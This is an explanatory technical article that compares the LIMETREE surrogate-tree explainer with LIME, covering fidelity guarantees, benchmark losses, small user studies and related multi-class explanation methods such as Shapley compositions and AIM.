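The path to a leaf fixes the values of the segments it tests and leaves the others free. Setting all the free segments to 1 gives the leaf's minimal point. Each leaf has only one, because any other vector in the leaf has at least one more zero. In Sokol and Flach's example with three features, a leaf that requires the first and third to be off contains (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its minimal point is (0, 1, 0).

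The software turns each minimal point back into a picture, runs the black box on it and replaces the leaf's averages with the result. This requires at most one extra query per leaf. The software can't do the same for the branching points inside the tree, because several of them may share a minimal point. For example, every branching point on the path where all tested segments are visible would get the probabilities of the original picture.

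In the running example, the minimal points of the two leaves are the original picture and the picture with only the face. The table lists the probabilities of "tennis ball", "golden retriever" and "Labrador" in that order.

| Version of the picture | Black box | Base tree | Corrected tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both segments kept | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.065, 0.135 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Only the ball kept | 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.065, 0.135 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
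| Only the face kept | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Neither kept | 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Loss with equal weights | | 0.037 | 0.074 |

The correction removes all the error from two pictures but doubles the overall loss. It could not have lowered the loss, because the averages already gave those two leaves the smallest possible squared error. Both trees are consistent, in that every row adds up to 1, but both wrongly rank "golden retriever" above "Labrador" for the picture with neither segment.

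The corrected tree is guaranteed to match the black box at every minimal point. Each minimal point corresponds to one picture, because the representation is deterministic. The black box always returns the same probabilities for that picture, because it is assumed to be deterministic too. The software has stored those probabilities in the leaf that the minimal point reaches, so the tree returns them for that point.

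Both assumptions matter. In the loan example, one on/off vector can stand for a low or a middle income, so the leaf would store the output for whichever applicant the software happened to generate. A black box with random outputs could return a different value on the next query. But the one-to-one mapping in Sokol and Flach's statement is stricter than the proof needs. If a segment is already black, covering it changes nothing, so two vectors produce the same picture, and the tree can still be right about both.

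Sokol and Flach say the guarantee covers explanations taken from the tree's structure, such as counterfactuals and rules. For rules, this depends on how the user reads them. The corrected tree contains the rule "if the ball is covered, then golden retriever, 0.85". This is exactly right if it means covering only the ball. It is false as a general rule about pictures with a covered ball, because covering the face as well changes the prediction to "Labrador".

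### The complete tree

The third variant keeps splitting until every on/off vector has its own leaf. In the running example, this takes one more level, which tests the face. With the ball visible, this test separates 0.90 for "tennis ball" from 0.70. With the ball covered, it separates "golden retriever" from "Labrador". The loss falls to 0, and the tree shows that the effect of the face depends on whether the ball is visible.

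The complete tree matches the black box on every on/off vector. It tests all $d$ features on every path, so each of its $2^d$ leaves holds exactly one of the $2^d$ vectors, and averaging over one vector leaves its probabilities unchanged. Each vector is also the minimal point of its own leaf, so the first guarantee applies to all of them, under the same two assumptions.

The guarantee also requires the black box to have processed all $2^d$ versions. The software should list these versions rather than sample them at random, because 256 random draws for a picture with eight segments would include only about 162 of the 256 versions. At 100 pictures per second, the black box processes all 256 in under three seconds. Twenty segments make 1,048,576 versions, which would take nearly three hours, and thirty segments would take about four months.

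A complete tree is therefore a lookup table. In the running example, it contains the same information as the four-row table that introduced the example. The tree has perfect fidelity because it records the model's answer for every way of covering the segments, without compressing anything, so its fidelity doesn't show that a simple model has captured how a complicated one behaves. The guarantee is still useful because a user can get exact answers to any question about covering these segments, though not about other pictures.

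Sokol and Flach respond to the concern about tree size by arguing that people seldom need to see the whole tree. A counterfactual or an answer to a what-if question is as short from a tree with 256 leaves as from one with four. Rules get longer as the tree gets deeper, but for an image, the software can show a rule as a single picture with some segments covered. They also expect the number of features to be small, because separate patches of background can count as one feature. Each feature removed by merging halves the number of queries, but also removes a distinction the user could have asked about.

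A complete tree yields more counterfactuals for each prediction. In the preprint, Sokol and Flach warn that these extra counterfactuals leak information about a black box that may be proprietary, but in the later journal version they count them as an advantage for interpretability. Both points are true, and which matters more depends on who owns the model and who is asking for the explanation.

Someone with access to the black box doesn't always need the complete tree. The preprint also suggests using a smaller corrected tree to find good what-if questions, then sending them straight to the black box. Each question takes one query and gets an exact answer.

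### Six explanations of one photograph

Sokol and Flach demonstrate LIMETREE on a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments. The black-box model gives the photograph a probability of 99.28% for "tennis ball", 0.67% for "golden retriever" and 0.04% for "Labrador retriever". Segment 8 contains most of the ball, and segment 3 contains the dog's face. Segment 2, next to the ball, includes the ball's white stripe. Segments are covered in black.

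| Explanation | How LIMETREE produces it | An example from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of the tree | Shows the tests and the leaves | Tests segment 8, then segment 7 or segment 3 |
| Feature importance | Adds up how much the splits on each segment reduce the error | Segment 8 first, followed by 1, 3 and 6 |
| Rule | Lists the conditions on the path to a leaf | Segments 3 to 6 kept and the rest covered: Labrador, 98% |
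| Exemplar | Shows a copy from a leaf that predicts the chosen class | Only segments 7 and 8 kept: tennis ball, 97% |
| What-if | Looks up a change that the user proposes | Segment 8 covered: golden retriever, 97% |
| Counterfactual | Searches for the smallest change that gives another class | Segment 8 kept, but 2, 3 and 7 covered: golden retriever, 54% |

In LIME's explanations of the same photograph, the ball has a large negative effect on both breeds and the face has a large positive one. Segment 1 counts towards "golden retriever", possibly because it shows the long coat, and segment 2 counts against "Labrador". Sokol and Flach find it hard to work out from these explanations how the network tells the breeds apart. Subtracting one breed's coefficients from the other's, as in the previous section, would help, but each segment would still have only a single average effect.

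When the ball is covered, the tree in the drawing favours "Labrador" if the face is covered too, and narrowly favours "golden retriever" if the face is visible. The what-if answer gives "golden retriever" 97% when only the ball is covered. Both can be right because the leaf for the visible face includes 64 versions of the photograph, many of them mostly black, and evidently shows their average. The version with only the ball covered is that leaf's minimal point, so a corrected tree would show 97% there instead of a near tie. A user who took the drawing as an answer to "what if the ball weren't there?" would be badly misled.

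Feature importance leaves out even more. In the running example, splitting on the ball removes 75% of the error and splitting on the face removes the other 25%. The 25% doesn't show which classes the face affects or in which direction, and importance values are never negative. A user needs the drawing or counterfactuals to interpret them.

Sokol and Flach's argument that the six types of explanation are consistent depends on all six coming from a single tree. In the demonstration, they don't. The drawing comes from a tree limited to two levels, which has no test on segment 1 or 6, yet the importance scores rank both segments near the top. The what-if answer comes from the black box itself, and the shortest exemplars come from a complete tree. A complete tree could supply all six types, but a drawing of its 256 leaves would be hard to read.

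Sokol and Flach searched the complete tree for exemplars, the versions of the image with the most segments covered that the network still labels "tennis ball". Those with the fewest visible segments keep two, the ball and either segment 1, 3 or 7. The exemplars therefore show, as large coefficients don't, that the ball segment alone on a black background is not enough for this network to predict "tennis ball".

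### Counterfactuals with conditions

To find a counterfactual, the software looks for leaves that predict the class the user wants and picks the version of the picture with the fewest covered segments. The correction uses minimal points because the minimal point in any leaf is the version closest to the original picture, so an unrestricted search will return it.

In the running example, the smallest change that produces "golden retriever" is to cover the ball, and a corrected one-split tree gives the resulting probability exactly. The smallest change that produces "Labrador" is to cover both segments. The one-split tree can't find this change because neither of its leaves gives "Labrador" the highest probability. A corrected tree gives the right probabilities for the counterfactuals it finds, but it can miss others.

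Users can also set conditions. In their preprint, Sokol and Flach describe questions such as why a picture shows a golden retriever and not a Labrador, given that one segment is covered and despite two others being visible. The search then skips any version that breaks the conditions. This can lead it away from the minimal points, which are the only points where the corrected tree is guaranteed to match the black box. If a user of the one-split tree asks for "golden retriever" with the face covered, the search returns a picture with the ball covered as well, with a probability of 0.85, but the black box classifies that picture as a Labrador. The complete tree would correctly show that the request is impossible, and so would one query to the black box.

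Two conditional questions about the tennis ball photograph have surprising answers. If segment 8 must stay visible, the smallest change that makes the network predict "golden retriever" is covering segments 2, 3 and 7. Covering 2 and 7 makes sense, since they surround the ball and probably contain parts of it. But segment 3 is the dog's face, and covering it seems an odd way to get the prediction "golden retriever". If segment 8 must be covered, the network can still predict "tennis ball" if segment 1 is covered too. Perhaps the white stripe in segment 2 is enough for that prediction once less of the dog is visible, or perhaps the network responds strangely to black patches. The tree can't distinguish these explanations, because it only records what the network predicts.

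The preprint reports different results for what looks like the same photograph, with "tennis ball" at 99.56%. Covering only two segments beside the ball makes "golden retriever" the top class, at 91%. With the ball covered, no change brings back "tennis ball". Covering three segments that include the ball and part of the face makes "volcano" the top class, at 17%. Both versions of the paper use complete trees for these searches, so if the trees meet the conditions of the guarantee, the difference must come from the photograph, the segment boundaries or the network, not the surrogate.

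## Does LIMETREE do better than LIME in measurements and with people?

LIMETREE's guarantees apply either to a few points per tree or to a complete tree, so experiments are needed to measure how well smaller trees match real models. Sokol and Flach compared LIMETREE's three variants with LIME on three image and two tabular datasets. On all five, a base tree matched the black box more closely than LIME's linear equations did. In a pilot study with eight people, participants gave more correct answers with LIMETREE than with LIME, but all of them found LIMETREE harder to use.

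### Five data sets

For the images, Sokol and Flach explained neural networks that other people had already trained. For the tables, they trained the models themselves.

| Data | Cases explained | Black box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1,659 | Inception v3 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | 9,714 | ResNet 56 | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 classes) | 9,665 | RepVGG | 77% |
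| Wine (13 features, 3 classes) | 36 | Logistic regression | 93% |
| Forest Covertypes (54 features, 7 classes) | 2,500 | Multi-layer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 86% |

In each case, they explained the three classes that the black box ranked highest. For images, they blacked out segments and ran the network on every possible combination of covered and uncovered segments, so the results contain no sampling noise. For each table row, they drew 10,000 points around it with the mixup sampler, split each feature at its quartiles in that sample and turned the resulting ranges into on/off codes. They ran LIME without feature selection.

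The next table shows the average loss over the three classes, on the 0 to 1 scale from the previous section. The base tree's depth was 66% of its maximum. The corrected tree's depth was 75% of its maximum for images and 100% for tabular data.

| Data | LIME | Base tree | Corrected tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0272 | 0.0048 | 0.0053 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0691 | 0.0217 | 0.0278 | 0 |
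| CIFAR-100 | 0.0242 | 0.0048 | 0.0054 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest Covertypes | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

For the top class alone on ImageNet, LIME's loss was 0.0367 and the base tree's was 0.0060. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 19 percentage points for LIME and 8 for the tree, a difference a user could notice.

The losses vary a lot from picture to picture. On ImageNet, the base tree's loss has a standard deviation of 0.0047, almost as large as its average. But with 1,659 photographs, the uncertainty in the average is only about 0.0001, so chance can't explain the tree's advantage. The Wine test set has only 36 cases, but Sokol and Flach got comparable results when they repeated the experiment on all 178 wines.

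The complete tree's loss of 0 on images follows from how the software builds it. The base tree's result is more interesting because that tree has to group different pictures together.

### Is the tree really simpler?

Sokol and Flach summarise the results by saying that the base tree is more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. The two thirds is the tree's depth as a share of its maximum depth, while LIME's complexity is 100% because it keeps a coefficient for every feature. These percentages measure different things, so comparing them makes the tree look much smaller than it is.

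Suppose a picture has 12 segments. A tree with two thirds of the maximum depth has eight levels and up to 256 leaves. If each leaf holds probabilities for three classes, the tree contains 768 numbers, plus its tests. LIME's three equations each have 12 coefficients and an intercept, for 39 numbers in total. A tree with roughly as many numbers as LIME would have 13 leaves and could be four levels deep, or one third of the maximum. Counting leaves instead of levels, as LIMETREE's other complexity measure does, wouldn't help, because the tree with 256 leaves would then have a complexity of only 6% (a complete tree has 4,096 leaves).

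A large tree is much harder to read as a drawing, though its size matters little to someone who only wants a counterfactual. The main comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that a fairly deep tree fits better than a linear equation, but not that the tree is easier to understand.

A linear equation can fit better than a deep tree. If each of the 12 segments added the same fixed amount to a probability, LIME would have no error (ignoring any ridge penalty), while an eight-level tree would leave a third of the variation unexplained. The tree's large advantage on real images therefore suggests that the effect of one segment often depends strongly on which others are visible, as it does for the dog and the ball. LIME's error on the images can hardly have another source, since the software fitted it to every version of each picture.

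The tabular results are harder to interpret because some of the tree's advantage on Forest Covertypes may come from memorising the points used to fit it. Sokol and Flach describe no separate test sample. With 54 features, two thirds of the maximum depth is about 36 levels, easily enough to put almost every distinct code among the 10,000 sampled points in its own leaf. The base tree's loss on this dataset is the same as the complete tree's to three decimal places, which suggests that it had already separated nearly everything the on/off codes could separate. This problem doesn't arise for images because the fit covers every on/off vector, leaving no new ones to test. For both kinds of data, a test on realistic inputs would be more informative.

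### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments compare LIMETREE only with LIME. Sokol and Flach explain that few explainers handle several classes at once, and few have a surrogate they could access directly. But they could have built other useful comparisons from the same parts, such as a linear surrogate with an added term for each pair of segments. With 12 segments, it would need 79 numbers per class, still fewer than the 256 in the tree, and it would show how much of the tree's advantage comes from simple interactions.

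Comparing LIMETREE with separate trees for each class would be even more useful, because it would show how much fit LIMETREE loses by keeping its explanations consistent across classes. In the running example, separate one-split trees fitted somewhat better than the shared tree, but the difference on real images could be larger or smaller.

The published losses probably all come from one set of trees, and if so, they can't show how much sharing splits among classes increases the loss. Sokol and Flach report the loss for each class separately, from one tree that models all three, and they also describe building separate trees for the top class, the top two and the top three. However, the top class has exactly the same loss and standard deviation whether its tree modelled one class or three, for every data set and variant. Apart from rounding, the two-class losses are also half the sum of the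 first two classes' individual losses, and the three-class losses are half the sum of all three. These matches would be very unlikely if the trees had different splits.

LIMETREE is fast enough to be practical. Both methods need the same queries to the black box, and in these experiments fitting one tree of up to 20 levels was faster than fitting LIME's three equations. Fitting a 40-level tree took about a quarter of a second longer than LIME.

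### Why the corrected tree fails on tables

The corrected tree did nearly as well as the base tree on images but very badly on tabular data. On the Wine dataset, the correction made the tree worse than a surrogate that ignores its input. The corrected tree's loss was 0.580, while always giving each of the three classes a probability of one third would result in a loss of at most 0.333.

Sokol and Flach attribute this to the random step in turning an on/off vector back into a table row. The loan example shows how this step can increase the error. The code for "different income range, same years range" covers two cells, with outputs of 0.20 and 0.60. A base tree stores their average, 0.40, and has a mean squared error of 0.04. A corrected tree generates one applicant with this code and stores that applicant's output. If it stores 0.20, it is right for the low-income cell and off by 0.40 for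 the middle-income cell, so its mean squared error is 0.08. Storing 0.60 gives the same error.

Replacing a leaf's average with the output for one randomly chosen member of the leaf doubles the expected squared error. That would raise the loss on Wine from 0.008 to about 0.016, still far below 0.580. The generated wines must therefore differ systematically from the sampled wines that land in the same leaves.

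One likely reason is that the tree stops splitting once a leaf contains only one code, which may happen after it has tested, say, seven of the 13 features. The leaf's minimal point then has the six untested features switched on, meaning they are in the same ranges as in the explained wine, even if the sampled wine in that leaf had them in different ranges. The software would then store the output for a wine much closer to the explained one than the sampled wine was. The sampled wines are also blends of real ones, so they keep some of the natural relations between features, but a wine generated from an on/off vector may not.

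Whatever the exact cause, the corrected tree is best avoided for tables recoded in this way. A base tree doesn't have this problem because it never has to turn a code back into a row.

### Eight people, two methods

For the pilot study, Sokol and Flach recruited eight unpaid participants aged 18 to 45. Six had a background in machine learning and three were familiar with explainable AI. Each participant used both methods in random order, without knowing which was which.

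For each method, the participants saw a picture split into three segments with one object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. The explanations covered the two most relevant classes for each object, such as "golden retriever" and "Labrador" for the dog. LIME needed six explanations, while LIMETREE needed a single tree with six probabilities in every leaf. A short tutorial taught them how to read the tree.

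They then answered six questions per method about how one object affected the model's confidence in another. For example, would the cat's presence decrease, increase or not affect the model's confidence that the picture contained a dog? Sokol and Flach chose this form because it favours neither method, whereas asking how important a segment was would have suited LIME and asking what would happen without it would have suited the tree. The participants had already answered similar questions from intuition alone, and those answers had little in common with the later ones, which suggests that people used the explanations.

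LIMETREE helped the participants answer "25% more of the questions correctly" than LIME. The wording fits a gain of 25 percentage points slightly better than a relative gain of 25%, but Sokol and Flach give no scores that would settle it. The difference matters with so few people. Eight participants answering six questions give 48 answers per method. Suppose that 24 were right with LIME:

| Meaning of "25% more" | Right with LIMETREE | Gain in percentage points | Rough 95% interval |
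|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 36 of 48 | 25 | 6 to 44 |
| 25% in relative terms | 30 of 48 | 12.5 | −7 to 32 |

The intervals treat all the answers as independent, but answers from one person tend to be alike, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, under the relative reading, they would not rule out that LIMETREE made no difference.

In the study's clearest result, all eight participants rated LIME as easy or very easy and extracting explanations from the tree as difficult or very difficult. With only eight participants, the true share of similar people who would give each rating could still be as low as about 63%, but the result is enough to show that the tree has a usability problem, especially since most participants knew about machine learning. The study is far too small to estimate how much LIMETREE improves understanding, or to show whether people without that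 background would benefit at all.

The task also favored trees because the pictures had only three segments. Such a picture has only eight versions, so the tree can't have more than three levels or eight leaves. With 11 segments, a tree could have hundreds of leaves, while each LIME explanation would only grow from three coefficients to 11. Sokol and Flach expect software to extract counterfactuals and other explanations automatically, so people wouldn't have to read the tree diagram. That may well solve the problem, but the participants didn't test such software.

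People found LIME's explanations easy but did worse with them, so Sokol and Flach suggest that they misread the explanations and were overconfident. LIME's coefficients may also have been misleading themselves, and the pilot study doesn't separate the two causes. In the running example, the coefficients would give the right direction for all six pairs of segment and class, so any mistakes would have to come from the reader. In the review "not good", however, the effect of "good" changes direction depending on whether "not" is present, and no single coefficient can show that.

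### Finding a flaw with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran larger studies when they introduced LIME. In one, people recruited online chose between two classifiers for posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier learnt from the original newsgroup posts, which contained telltale words such as "Posting", and the other from a version with many of those words removed. The original classifier scored better on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy alone would have meant picking the wrong one.

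The participants knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words in each explanation. The explanations came either from LIME or from a "greedy" method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The researchers picked the documents either at random or with an algorithm that looks for explanations covering many important words without repeating them. They tested each combination of explanation method and document selection with 100 people. People were good at finding the better classifier in every version. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better still when the algorithm chose the documents. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so the study doesn't measure how much explanations help people choose.

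In the second study, people improved the worse classifier by marking words in LIME's explanations that it shouldn't use. Ten people went first, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and another five on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes per classifier and removed about 200 words when the algorithm chose the documents. Accuracy on the web pages improved, even though the participants had never seen those pages.

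The third study tested the classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed them the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

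The change is large, but some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without an explanation. A group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how many did so.

In all three studies, the classifier relied on something that should not have mattered. Participants only had to recognise a suspicious word or patch, without needing to know how large its effect was or how it combined with others. LIME is well suited to this kind of task, and there is little reason to expect LIMETREE to do much better.

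### Predicting what a model will do

It is harder to use an explanation to predict how a model will treat new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. The researchers compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation, using one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some students took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

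In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations added, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an altered version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so students couldn't do well by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal also kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation of an input includes an estimate of the model's output for it.

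| | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME on census records was the only combination of method and data that clearly improved accuracy. Its p-value was 0.014, but this was the best of ten such comparisons. If none of the methods had any effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would look this good would still be about 13%. The result is encouraging, but it needs repeating. Practice may also have helped, since students made the same predictions twice. It can't have helped much in general, because students who saw a combination of four kinds of explanation for the census data improved by only 0.3 points.

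One film review shows how LIME can fail at this task. The model classified a short sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME's explanation listed five words, all with weights below 0.04, and a baseline of 0.91, so it gave no sign that changing three of those words would reverse the prediction. LIME had estimated the effect of deleting words, which is a poor guide to the effect of replacing them. "Devoid" wasn't in the original review, so it couldn't appear in the explanation. A complete LIMETREE tree would have the same limitation, because its on/off features also record only whether each original word is present.

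The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for both reviews (4.8 out of 7) and census records (5.4), although it hardly helped with reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more often right after explanations they rated highly. This is a good reason not to treat the ease ratings in the LIMETREE pilot as a measure of understanding.

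Such ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), non-experts rated LIME's explanations −0.30 on a scale from "confusing" to "clear", where 0 is neutral. They rated explanations from the researchers' own framework, which uses a large language model, 1.05. All eight people in the LIMETREE pilot, most of whom knew about machine learning, found LIME easy. In both studies, the researchers tested their own method against LIME, so they may have presented their own explanations more carefully.

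### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also misunderstand explanations that are entirely correct. Xuan, Small, Sokol and colleagues studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) with 200 participants in the United Kingdom. They used a logistic regression and a small decision tree that predicted a person's risk of disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and insulin. Both models are transparent, so the researchers could ensure that every explanation was accurate and rule out poor fidelity as the cause of any false conclusions participants drew.

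About half the participants saw explanations of each model, in four forms: the model itself, a chart of feature importance, a map of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements, and a counterfactual. For each form, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge one statement as true or false. The other sounded relevant but went beyond the explanation, so the correct answer was "impossible to infer". For example, a chart may show how important insulin is, but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk.

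Participants understood the importance charts and the maps significantly better than the other two forms, counterfactuals and the models themselves. But they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the charts and maps, and participants who did so were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer. The statements had to differ between the four forms, so part of the difference may exist because some statements were more tempting than others.

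Xuan and colleagues didn't test LIME, so their study only indirectly supports the idea that the people in the LIMETREE pilot found LIME easy but still misread it. LIME's coefficients have a direction, so the mistake about insulin would be less likely. A more likely mistake is to assume that a coefficient's effect stays the same whatever else changes, such as whether the ball is in view.

Better fidelity doesn't guarantee that people will understand more, either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The data were artificial time series, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Fewer people predicted accurately with less correct explanations, but even with fully correct ones, only some scored well above chance. Some people who predicted accurately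 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. LIMETREE's lower loss may therefore help some users and not others, which a study would have to measure directly.

The form of a LIMETREE explanation may matter as much as its fidelity. Its importance scores are the same kind of measure as the decision-tree charts in the study by Xuan and colleagues, so users may make the same mistakes with them. A user who sees the face's score in the running example could easily conclude that the face supports "tennis ball", the predicted class, when it mostly affects the two breeds. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations that cover what it leaves out. For the dog and the ball, the software could show the importance chart next to two counterfactuals, one leading to "golden retriever" and the other to "Labrador".

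## What other methods explain several classes together?

LIMETREE keeps explanations of several classes consistent by taking them all from one tree. Other methods get a similar result by explaining ratios between probabilities, training one network to explain every class, or comparing two classes directly. Not all of these methods are local surrogates, and some need access to more than the model's inputs and outputs.

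### Ratios between classes

Shapley values divide one number among the features, but a classifier with three classes outputs three numbers that must add up to 1. In the running example, adding the ball's Shapley values for the three classes to the probabilities for the picture with both segments covered gives 0.80 for "tennis ball", −0.185 for "golden retriever" and 0.385 for "Labrador". No classifier could output these numbers, because a probability can't be negative. Working with each class's log odds prevents negative probabilities, but the three probabilities then add up to 1.07.

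Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, solve both problems with log-ratios. The log-ratio of two classes, $\log(p_a/p_b)$, is positive if class $a$ is more probable than class $b$. Here are the log-ratios of "golden retriever" to "Labrador":

| Version of the picture | Golden retriever | Labrador | Log-ratio |
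|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kept | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| Only the ball kept | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.61 |
| Only the face kept | 0.85 | 0.10 | +2.14 |
| Both segments kept | 0.08 | 0.02 | +1.39 |

Uncovering both segments raises the log-ratio by 1.93. The face adds 2.68 if it is uncovered first and 3.00 if it is uncovered after the ball, so its contribution is the average, +2.84. The ball's contribution is −0.91. The face therefore multiplies the probability of "golden retriever" relative to "Labrador" by about 17, and the ball multiplies it by about 0.4.

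The same calculation works for every pair of classes:

| | Tennis ball over golden retriever | Golden retriever over Labrador | Tennis ball over Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | +4.92 | −0.91 | +4.01 |
| Face | −0.55 | +2.84 | +2.28 |

In each row, the last number is the sum of the other two, apart from rounding, so the comparisons can't contradict each other. Noé and colleagues call a feature's full set of contributions its Shapley composition. They prove that, when addition is defined using log-ratios, it is the only quantity with three properties. Features that always make the same difference get equal contributions, the contributions add up to the whole change in the prediction, and combining two models combines their contributions in the same way. Their calculation starts from the average prediction over the data, also in log-ratios, whereas the example here starts from a covered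 picture.

Log-ratios also weaken the interaction that caused errors in the linear surrogates. The face adds much less to the probability of "golden retriever" when the ball is in view, partly because "tennis ball" then leaves little probability for the breeds. On the log-ratio scale, the face's effect is nearly the same with or without the ball. Rebuilding the predictions for all four pictures from these contributions gives a loss of 0.002, compared with 0.010 for the three linear surrogates and 0.037 for the one-split tree. The probabilities are invented, so these losses are weak evidence of how well the method would fit a real network.

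The drawback is that log-ratios give tiny probabilities a lot of weight. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, if the other class's probability doesn't change. With a thousand classes, most of the explanation could be about very unlikely classes. Log-ratios are also undefined when either probability is exactly 0.

Shapley compositions need only the black box's outputs and a sample of data, but the computation grows with the number of features, and the published algorithm assumes that the features are independent. For one demonstration with handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues reduced 64 pixels to six features. One picture can show up to four classes. With more classes, a user has to look at selected comparisons or read a bar chart for each feature.

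### One explainer for every class

In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to produce the explanations. Their method, AIM, takes a text and outputs a table of weights with one row per word and one column per class. LIME fits new equations for every text, but AIM learns from a whole training set and then explains a new text in one pass. A second network learns which words to keep in the altered copies, whereas LIME chooses these words at random.

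If $w_{ic}$ is the weight of word $i$ for class $c$, AIM's estimate for that class is

$$g_c(z') = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i w_{ic} z'_i\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\sum_i w_{ik} z'_i\right)}$$

This formula, called a softmax, makes the estimates add up to 1 for every altered copy. But AIM learns only from the class the black box ranks first on each copy, so it treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

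To test the columns, Vo and colleagues kept the ten most important words for a class, masked the rest and checked whether the black box then predicted that class. They also measured how much the word lists for different classes overlapped.

| Data | Classes | Success with AIM | Success with LIME | Overlap with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 98–99% | about 50% | 0.4% |
| HateXplain posts | 2 | 88–89% | 24–74% | 3.7% |
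| AG News articles | 4 | 55–85% | 23–27% | 9.2% |

AIM did much better than LIME on all three data sets, but less well with four classes than with two. Vo and colleagues suspect that some articles are hard to assign to a single topic, which makes the word lists overlap more. LIME's lists for AG News overlapped by about half. For an article about the drug Vioxx, six of the ten words LIME chose for "World" were also in its list for "Sci/Tech". AIM chose words such as "attacks" and "lawyer" for "World" and "scientist" and "data" for "Sci/Tech".

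LIME's success rates add up to about 100% across the classes in each data set, as they would if LIME gave the same ten words for every class, because the black box can predict only one class from those words. The test may have produced such lists by choosing words by the size of their coefficients and ignoring the signs. With two classes, the coefficients have the same sizes but opposite signs, so the lists would be almost identical. If the test did ignore the signs, the comparison makes LIME look worse than it would to a user who reads them.

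Some classes would fail this test no matter how good the explanation is. In the running example, the black box predicts "Labrador" only when both segments are covered, so keeping either segment prevents that prediction. AIM's text explainer can't show this either, because its weights are never negative, so a word can't count against a class.

### Curves that depend on the reference class

Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change a softmax's output, so many different tables of weights can give exactly the same predictions. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading this can be, even when people can see the whole model.

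One paper studies generalised additive models in which each feature has a curve for each class. The model adds up a class's curves to get its raw score, then uses a softmax to turn the raw scores into probabilities. In a small example with one feature and three classes, six different sets of curves give identical predictions, even though the curves all rise in one set, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. In all six models, one class's probability rises with the feature and the other two fall.

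The face's log-ratio contributions in the running example have the same ambiguity:

| Choice of zero | Tennis ball | Golden retriever | Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | +2.28 | +2.84 | 0 |
| Golden retriever | −0.55 | 0 | −2.84 |
| Average of the three | +0.58 | +1.13 | −1.71 |

All three rows give the same probabilities, but the face seems to support "tennis ball" in two of them and count against it in the third.

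For a small change in a feature, the change in a class's log probability is

$$\Delta \log p_k = \Delta f_k - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta f_j$$

where $f_k$ is the feature's curve for class $k$. The class gains probability only if its curve rises faster than the average curve, weighted by the current probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose two axioms. A class's curve should rise where the class's log probability rises on average and fall where it falls on average, and the curves should have no unnecessary jumps. For each feature, their method adds the same correction to every class's curve, which changes the shapes of the curves but none of the predictions.

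They tried this on records of nearly four million births in the United States, with one class for survival and 11 for causes of death. The usual charts set the curve for survival to zero, which made all 11 causes of death appear to become less likely as birth weight rose to 3 kg. A medical expert asked why the causes didn't differ more. The corrected curves showed that deaths from accidents were less likely for the smallest babies, and that the risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kg.

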